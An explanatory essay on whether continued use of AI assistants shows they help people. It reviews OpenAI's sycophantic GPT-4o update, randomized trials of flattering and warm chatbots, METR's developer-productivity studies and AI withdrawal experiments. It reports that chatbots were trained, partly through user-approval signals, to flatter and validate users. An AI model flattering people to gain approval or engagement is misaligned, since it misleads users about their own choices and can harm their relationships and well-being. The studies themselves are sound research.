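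A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights of the training signals could favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, so training can produce flattery even if nobody at the company wants it.

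OpenAI had also run an A/B test of the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, so it had to choose between the users' reactions and the experts' unease. It went with the users and later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the A/B test compared several candidate versions, including one that employees called HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway.

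A more flattering version of the chatbot apparently raised actual return visits. But the update also changed the chatbot's memory and gave it more recent information, and either change could have brought people back. The employees' account includes no figure for the increase, so it is impossible to say how much of it came from flattery or whether it would have lasted.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which had brought gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

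### What a return visit counts

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, the company wrote that it cares less about how much time people spend in the product than about whether they get what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

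Counting returning users is a sensible improvement on counting minutes. If a man who asked about his lab results comes back a month later with new ones, the first answer probably helped. But a woman who comes back every evening to hear that her sister is to blame for their quarrel is also a returning user, and she may add more to the daily count than he does.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want the figure to rise. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can reach such a goal by making its product more useful, so the memo doesn't show that OpenAI meant to bring flattery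 back. But a team with ten weeks to meet a target for daily users has little reason to rely on a measure of satisfaction that is slow to produce results.

### Advice that takes the user's side

To measure how flattery affects people, Cheng and colleagues assigned it at random in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that took their side and others got one that criticized them.

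| Rating on a seven-point scale | Effect of the flattering chatbot |
|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | up 1.03 points (25%) |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | down 0.49 points (10%) |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | up 0.46 points (9%) |
| Likely to use it again for similar questions | up 0.61 points (13%) |

People who had talked to the flattering chatbot also trusted it more. Both groups called their chatbot "objective" and "fair" about equally often, which suggests that many people didn't notice the flattery.

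In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had sided against them, and then read one reply. The effects were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery influenced them just as much.

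A serious weakness of these results, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that no group talked to a neutral chatbot. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of flattery and scolding, and people may have wanted to return to the flattering chatbot mainly because the alternative was unpleasant. The researchers explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

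It is also unclear whether the participants in the live chats were worse off. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody judged who had been at fault. If a chatbot talked someone out of apologizing for something that wasn't their fault, it may have helped them. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem because other people had already judged them, but the participants had no real relationship to repair.

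### Three weeks of agreement

A later series of studies, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing comparison. The researchers built a neutral chatbot by adding a second step that removed validating language from the model's answers. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which they had done or were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

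Compared with the neutral group, people with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD), though they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the flattering group.

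The loss in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classed that outcome as exploratory. They found no difference between the chatbots in how good or bad people felt overall, and flattery didn't make people less humble about their own opinions. The study compared two chatbots, so it doesn't show that people would have been better off with no chatbot.

In another study, of 1,099 people, those who had discussed a conflict once with a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to a neutral one, and were just as willing to consider that person's perspective. This suggests that much of the effect on people's judgment in the earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues came from the critical chatbot. But the questions were different, and someone can become less willing to apologize without blaming the other person more.

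Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants talk briefly to all three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and then choose the one they would most want to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6 percent chose the flattering chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

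People seem to have chosen the flattering chatbot for its company, and they did not think its advice was better. Defenders of continued use can cite this in their favor. Someone who phones the friend who always agrees with her after a bad day at work knows what she will get and may be right to want it. The objection is that a chatbot user may not notice the harm. If her friends gradually come to seem less understanding, she is more likely to blame them than the chatbot.

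### Liking it less and wanting it more

If users tire of flattery, whether they return over several months might still be a good guide to their welfare, as it was in Meta's year-long experiment with notifications. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied relationship-seeking, which partly overlaps with flattery: the chatbot jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user.

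The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Multiplying the vector by 1 made the model very warm, while a multiplier of −1 made it cold and formal. They made five versions this way and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

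In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued linearly, the cold versions would catch up after about 12 more sessions. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful.

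A company that tested the versions for a day would therefore greatly overestimate how much people like the warm ones. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this explains why current assistants are so friendly, since developers train them mostly on people's reactions to single conversations. Very warm versions were less popular than moderately warm ones, which gives companies some reason to limit warmth. But the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to the most appealing level of warmth.

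Declining ratings should eventually reduce return visits, unless people keep wanting something they enjoy less. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this continued wanting. Every week, they asked participants how sad they felt when their conversations ended. People who used warm versions of the assistant were 6 points sadder than people who used cold ones, and the difference grew over the month. At the end of the month, the warm group was also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

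The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, and people can feel sad about losing something without being dependent on it. The researchers also classified individuals by how their answers changed. For 45 percent of them, liking and wanting rose together, as one would expect if the chatbot was good for them or at least fun. But 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less. Giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would put about one more person in that group, though the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.025 on a one-sided test for an increase).

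None of this measurably improved people's lives. The difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, so the trial could have detected a benefit about as large as the gain in mood from quitting Facebook in 2020. People who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics, although they had enjoyed their early conversations more.

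Kirk and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues found opposite trends in how well people felt understood by a chatbot, which matters for retention. In the British trial, people felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the decline was larger with the warm versions. In the American trial, people felt more understood over time, especially by the flattering chatbot. Only the American trial directly varied how much the chatbot agreed with people, so people may tire of warmth sooner than of agreement, though the trials also used different models.

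### Ratings, intentions and returns

These experiments measured how highly people rated a chatbot and whether they said they would use it again, but not whether they did. They therefore don't show that people return to flattering chatbots.

| Evidence | Ratings | Stated intention or choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | higher for flattery | more likely to use it again | not measured |
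| Ibrahim and colleagues | higher for flattery | 54.6% would continue with it | not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | higher for warmth, but the lead shrank | more interest in AI companionship | not measured |
| OpenAI's test of HH | users preferred its answers | none reported | more daily returns, according to four employees |

In both of the longer trials, the researchers scheduled the conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12, so the 84 percent completion rate among participants with a chatbot doesn't show how many would have returned without being paid.

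Stated intentions are a poor substitute for behavior, since a person may say after a pleasant conversation that she will return and then forget about it. Kirk and colleagues included one measure of behavior. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44 percent did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. Warmth clearly strengthened the feelings and desires people reported, but people with warm versions were no more likely on average to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people with the coldest version also did.

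The missing experiment would give some users of a real assistant a more flattering version for several months, let them use it as much or as little as they liked, and measure both their visits and their well-being. Companies already give some users a different version and track visits whenever they test an update.

### People who use chatbots most

Other studies measure how much people use chatbots but don't assign the amount at random. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers had wondered how a new humanlike voice would affect users, but it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

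*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Continued companionship use was associated with lower well-being, which the researchers link to less interaction with other people. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 108 had stopped using chatbots by the second. This measure of who kept using chatbots is closer to real retention than anything in the experiments, since nobody was paying people to keep talking to the app. But nearly two-thirds of the original 1,182 participants didn't answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which works only if their model of who dropped out is right.

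Neither study can show that chatbots made people worse off, because unhappy people may use them more. Early surveys of Facebook users had the same problem. The correlations are still a reason not to use retention alone as a measure of welfare, because some of the users who return most often are among the unhappiest.

The worst cases are much more serious than a small average effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users in a sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, since some people in any group that large are. But some of those in crisis had been returning for hours every day, and a retention figure would not have distinguished them from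 satisfied customers.

### Complaints and protests

The reaction to the April 2025 update is evidence that people don't always want more flattery. Within two days, users had complained so much that OpenAI withdrew a version its own testers had liked. These users noticed something the A/B test had not detected, but people who complain on social media are not typical users, and OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether the others would have stayed.

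One possible explanation is that users were comparing their chatbots' replies. A man whose chatbot tells him he is a genius may believe it until he sees that it says the same to everyone. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that people may like sycophancy less once they recognize it, just as they stop trusting a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. If so, flattery works best when it is mild enough to pass for good judgment, and most complaints will be about flattery that is obvious.

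Flattery may also be worth more to someone who has nobody else to talk to. Another study by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people got more emotional support from a flattering chatbot than from a neutral one (by 0.54 SD), and this was the kind of support they said they would normally want from friends and family. A chatbot can't make a widower less satisfied with his conversations with close friends if he has no close friends. Kirk and colleagues cite accounts of AI companions reducing loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Their own trial found no clear effect of warmth on loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10), but its participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the loneliest could have benefited even if the average participant did not.

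Some users have protested the removal of a flattering model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and people complained that they had lost a friend. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available after the protests, but announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users used GPT-4o every day.

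That could still be 800,000 people, or 0.1 percent of the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. They had kept choosing GPT-4o when newer models were available, so inertia alone is unlikely to explain their loyalty. They may have known better than OpenAI what was good for them, or they may have resembled the participants in the British trial who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Their protests fit both explanations, so their opinion of GPT-4o after a few months without it would be better evidence.

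## AI assistants that seem more useful than they are, and how to test for it

People might overrate an assistant for reasons other than flattery. In early 2025, a group of experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster, even though they could run the code it wrote and see whether it worked.

### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they knew well, having worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.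 When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with some of the best models then available. The developers completed 246 tasks.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by economists | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

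With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues also caution that AI probably helps more on new or unfamiliar projects, where the programmer knows less. The models tested are long out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more interesting than the slowdown, because better models don't necessarily correct it.

The developers' forecasts were a reasonable guide to which tasks would take longest. But nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who needs 70 minutes with AI never finds out that it would have taken 60 without. Screen recordings show that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts and checking answers. They also spent more of it waiting for answers, which may not feel like work.

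After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. A company with only that figure would probably have concluded that the tool saved them time. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers kept using it only because they misjudged its effect on their speed, and think they must have been getting something valuable from it. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Someone might reasonably prefer 70 minutes of easy work to 60 minutes of hard work. If so, retention was good evidence that developers valued the tool but poor evidence of how it affected their productivity.

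People can also underestimate how much an assistant helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which programmers finished a small, self-contained task 56 percent faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35 percent.

### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were an estimated 4 percent faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR (2026) considers them an unreliable guide to how much AI was speeding up developers by then.

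The main problem was that fewer developers were willing to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made more people refuse.

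Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would shorten six of them by 5 percent and the other four by 60 percent. If she leaves those four out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5 percent, when her average saving is 27 percent. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some idea where AI helped them, and the tasks they left out may well have been the ones where it helped most.

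The first trial had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

When a developer turns down $50 an hour because she would have to work without AI, her refusal is better evidence of how much she wants it than any survey answer. But the first trial showed that developers can want AI and be wrong about how much time it saves, and because she refused, researchers can't find out whether she is right. Similarly, researchers in 2018 couldn't measure how quitting Facebook would affect users who wanted more than $102 to do it.

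### What newer models show

The slowdown of early 2025 describes current tools poorly. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

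In informal polls, employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with the 1.9, since someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code instead. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this he estimates that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good as it used to be, though some of his colleagues disagree.

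AI therefore probably does make many programmers more productive now, but their own estimates are still a poor guide to how much. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. This difference makes sense because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data. METR (2026) also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

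Surveys like this are the most common evidence on whether AI makes developers productive, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of such tools at Microsoft. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed the research on coding assistants and found that positive effects are more common when researchers ask developers for their impressions than when they use objective measures.

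### Students who guessed right

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any similar tool. Everyone then answered five questions without AI and took another test a week later.

The students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test (0.27 SD, or about a third of a question). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so roughly three-quarters of the gain had lasted. They had studied for as long as the others but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they enjoyed studying more.

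The results depended on what students used AI for. About half of the AI users mainly asked it to explain things, and their higher scores lasted. About a third mainly had it draft their essays. Those essays were somewhat better, but the improvement disappeared when the same students wrote without AI a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

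Unlike METR's developers, the students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. Those who had studied without it overestimated the effect. Testing may explain why the students who used AI judged its effect better than the developers did, since a test shows students what they don't know, and developers get no comparable measure of the time they have saved.

The experiment covers a single study session, so it can't show what years of relying on AI do to people's abilities. Contractor and Reyes cite mixed results from workplaces. Customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI tool. Software engineers who used an assistant to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test taken without it. Doctors who perform endoscopies showed signs of losing skill after routinely working with AI.

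### What a month of chatbots is worth

Economists have begun to estimate the dollar value of AI assistants with the method they used for Facebook. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in March 2026 American users would have wanted $124.50 on average to give up AI chatbots for a month, up from $98 in July 2025. The median rose from $3.40 to $11.40 (the paper gives $2.27 for 2025 in some places).

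The researchers asked each user once whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next day, for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused each amount. The median is the amount at which the curve predicts that half of users would accept. For the mean, they counted anyone who would want more than $500 as wanting exactly $500.

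An example with ten invented users shows how the mean can be eleven times the median. Suppose their prices are $0, $1, $2, $5, $10, $13, $60, $200, $450 and $500. The median is $11.50. The mean is $124.10, and the last three users account for 93 percent of it. In the real survey, 12 percent of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they contribute about $60 to the mean, or nearly half of it. A typical user would therefore give up chatbots for the price of a lunch, while a minority would want much more.

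Both figures are rough. The 2025 median fell between the two lowest offers, $1 and $10, so it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The mean would have been higher if the researchers had offered more than $500.

The questions were hypothetical, so nobody stood to receive the money or lose access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer such questions differently from real ones. They argue that the bias should be about the same in both years, which would make the increase more trustworthy than the level. This is reasonable unless another year of publicity about AI changed what people thought they ought to say.

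Multiplying $124.50 by 12 months and 115 million users gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The Facebook experiment gives a reason not to treat this as a measure of welfare, because people asked for less money to stay off Facebook after a month without it. The chatbot total depends heavily on people who asked for very large sums to give up AI, and none of them had to spend a month without it. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI saves her a fifth of her time will also ask for too much money to give it up.

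The total may also be too low. When AI makes an employee more productive, much of the benefit goes to her employer, and she has no reason to include it in her price. METR also asked the workers in its survey how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of that month's pay. METR calls this weak evidence and suggests also asking employers, and actually taking away some respondents' access so that their answers have consequences.

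Researchers can use browsing records to study the value of chatbots without asking anyone for a price. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, analyzed records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from differences between people who adopt it and people who don't, they compared households whose earlier browsing suggested they would find ChatGPT more or less useful. Adopting it did not change the time people spent on productive tasks such as job searches, but it increased the time they spent on leisure sites. Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT roughly doubled people's efficiency at the productive tasks.

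This is some evidence that chatbots help, but the records don't show what people accomplished, so the doubling comes from an economic model. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, more than fourfold, is also hard to believe. And if people spend the saved hour on Facebook, they may gain less from it than the model assumes.

### Four ways to keep using something

The mechanisms that can keep people on social media against their interests work differently for AI assistants.

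Habit is probably weaker for some uses, because people often open an assistant with a question in mind and can stop when they have an answer. But someone who drafts every email with a chatbot may no longer ask herself whether it helps. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked office and other knowledge workers to avoid chatbots for four working days and open a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot. They collected 200 entries. But an urge can come from habit or from having a task to do, and counting urges doesn't separate the two.

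A self-control problem with social media usually means watching one more video, while with an AI assistant the temptation is to skip work. A student who plans to write her own essay may let a chatbot do it late at night, when the effort is immediate and the exam is weeks away. In the learning experiment, a third of the AI users mostly had the AI draft their essays, but this was a self-control problem only for those who had planned to write their own.

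Misjudged quality is probably a bigger problem for assistants than for social media, because people use assistants for work and advice, which are harder to judge than a funny video.

Pressure to use AI may come from work or school instead of friends. If a programmer's colleagues use AI and her manager compares their output, she may have to use it too, even if she would prefer that nobody did. This resembles the trap that keeps some students on TikTok, except that people outside the group may benefit, since customers may get better software whether or not the programmers enjoy making it. Researchers could test for such a trap by asking workers how much they would have to be paid to give up AI alone, and how much if their whole team gave it up.

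### How well the market corrects mistakes

Continued use should be better evidence of value for AI products than for social media, partly because users can check many of the answers, by running the code or following the recipe. But the developers in METR's study could check their code and still misjudged their speed, so checking is a better way to find out whether an answer is right than whether asking was worth the time.

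About a quarter of users in the Stanford survey had a paid subscription, sometimes through their employer, and a regular bill is a reason to reconsider keeping it. The rest pay nothing, so an assistant is as easy for them to keep as a free social media account.

Employers have a reason to measure what their staff produce and don't have to rely on how productive people feel, but the result depends a lot on what they count. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that write code alongside the developer increased the number of lines of code by 741 percent and the number of proposed changes by 65 percent, but the number of finished releases by only 20 percent. A company that counted lines of code would greatly overestimate what it was getting for its money.

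Switching between assistants is easy, and the average user in the Stanford survey had tried 2.6 of them. An assistant that is obviously worse than its rivals should therefore lose users. But competition does little to correct a fault that all assistants share, because a user who leaves one flattering assistant may well end up with another.

Continued use is also worse evidence of an assistant's usefulness when people cannot judge its advice for years, if ever. Someone who asks whether to leave her job will not find out what would have happened if she had done the opposite, so if the advice was bad but sounded wise, she has no reason to stop asking.

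Lost skills are a subtler problem because they make people want an assistant more. Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a report by hand and three with AI. After two years of relying on AI, she is out of practice and would need six hours by hand. Losing the assistant would now add three hours to each report, and the payment she would want for giving it up would reflect those three hours. But she is only one hour better off per report than if she had never used it. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Loss of skill would raise both retention and the consumer surplus that economists calculate from the payment she would want.

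Storing details about a user's job, health and way of writing may improve an assistant's answers, but it also makes the assistant harder to leave, because a competitor starts without those details. Continued use in the second year is therefore weaker evidence than continued use in the first month that the user prefers this assistant to others.

### Two weeks without AI

A withdrawal experiment randomly assigns people to give up AI assistants for a set period. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, about half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.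 All participants had agreed to quit for $40 a week. Most used AI mainly for practical purposes, and only about 3 percent of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

| Outcome during the two weeks | Effect of giving up AI |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | down 0.10 SD (p = 0.03) |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | up 0.18 SD |
| Social support | up 0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | up 0.14 SD, not significant |
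| Daily working time | down 0.05 SD, not significant |
| Emotional state | no significant effect |

Some participants said they had asked a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people lose small occasions for contact when a machine can answer their questions. But only 8 percent of those who spent two weeks without AI mentioned turning to others in this way, and 42 percent noticed little or no change in their social lives.

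People who quit Facebook in a 2018 experiment reported better mood but hardly any change in loneliness. In the AI experiment, people who quit felt less lonely but reported no improvement in mood. This difference between the studies is plausible, but neither was precise enough to establish it. The AI experiment's loneliness result is compatible with an effect from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The researchers had predicted that result and did not correct it for the other outcomes they tested.

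Dropouts are a more serious weakness. Only 74 percent of the comparison group completed the final survey, compared with 86 percent of those who gave up AI for two weeks and stood to receive an $80 bonus. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the people who left may still have differed from those who stayed. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and may have made more effort to see people because they expected to feel isolated.

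Two weeks after the experiment, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD, and felt more competent. They also reported using AI less than the comparison group did, but ChatGPT's records for the 326 people who shared them show no clear difference in use. Similarly, people who had quit Facebook in 2018 reported a larger fall in later use than their phones recorded. The AI experiment is therefore weak evidence that a short break changes how much people use assistants.

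The results don't show how useful the assistants were. People worked about as long without AI, but the researchers didn't measure how much they got done or how well. They also didn't ask participants to name a price before and after going without it. The Facebook experiment did, and found that some users had overvalued what they gave up.

### An experiment with three groups

A fuller experiment would randomly assign regular users to spend at least four weeks with no assistant, their usual assistant, or a less flattering version of it. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people are better off with the assistant than with whatever they do instead. Comparing the two versions would show whether the one that brings more people back also serves them better.

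People will know if they have no assistant, but they don't need to know which version they have, so comparing the two versions would avoid most of the problem of expectations. The researchers should let both groups with an assistant use it freely and track their visits for several months. If the less flattering version led to better decisions but fewer visits, retention would be a misleading target. If it kept just as many users, the company would have little reason to flatter them.

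Besides mood and loneliness, the researchers should measure things that users find hard to judge for themselves:

- the quality of work, rated by people who don't know whether the person had AI
- tests taken without help at the start, the end and some months later, to find out whether skills decline or recover
- decisions on problems with known answers, along with the user's own guess at how well she did

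As in the 2018 Facebook experiment, all participants should also state the smallest payment they would accept to go without the assistant for a later month, once before the experiment and once at the end, with a real chance of being held to their answer.

METR's experience shows that the heaviest users will be the hardest to recruit. Researchers could offer different payments at random and record who refuses each one, to see at least whom the results leave out. They could also assign whole teams or classes to go without AI, because when one person gives it up alone, her colleagues still ask a chatbot instead of her.

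### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
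| 0.2 SD | about 390 | about 1,180 |
| 0.06 SD | about 4,360 | about 13,080 |

The larger effect is about the size of the change that three weeks of flattery caused in people's satisfaction with their social lives, and the smaller is the gain in mood from quitting Facebook in 2020. The 500 people who completed the final survey in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues would be enough to detect an effect of about 0.25 SD in a simple comparison. Repeated surveys made the experiment more sensitive than that, but it could still easily have missed a change in mood as small as the one from quitting Facebook.

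Imperfect compliance raises the required sample size. If only 81 percent of a group stay off AI, as in the two-week experiment, and the others get no benefit, an effect of 0.06 SD shrinks to about 0.049 SD on average, and each group needs about 6,600 people. Correcting for three comparisons between the groups would add about a third. Adjusting for a baseline survey would cut the required sample roughly in half if people's answers at the start had a correlation of 0.7 with their answers at the end.

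At $40 a week, paying 4,360 people to go without AI for four weeks would cost about $700,000. Comparing two versions requires no such payments, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could include far more than 4,360 people in each group. The company would mainly have to add surveys and skill tests to its usual A/B tests.
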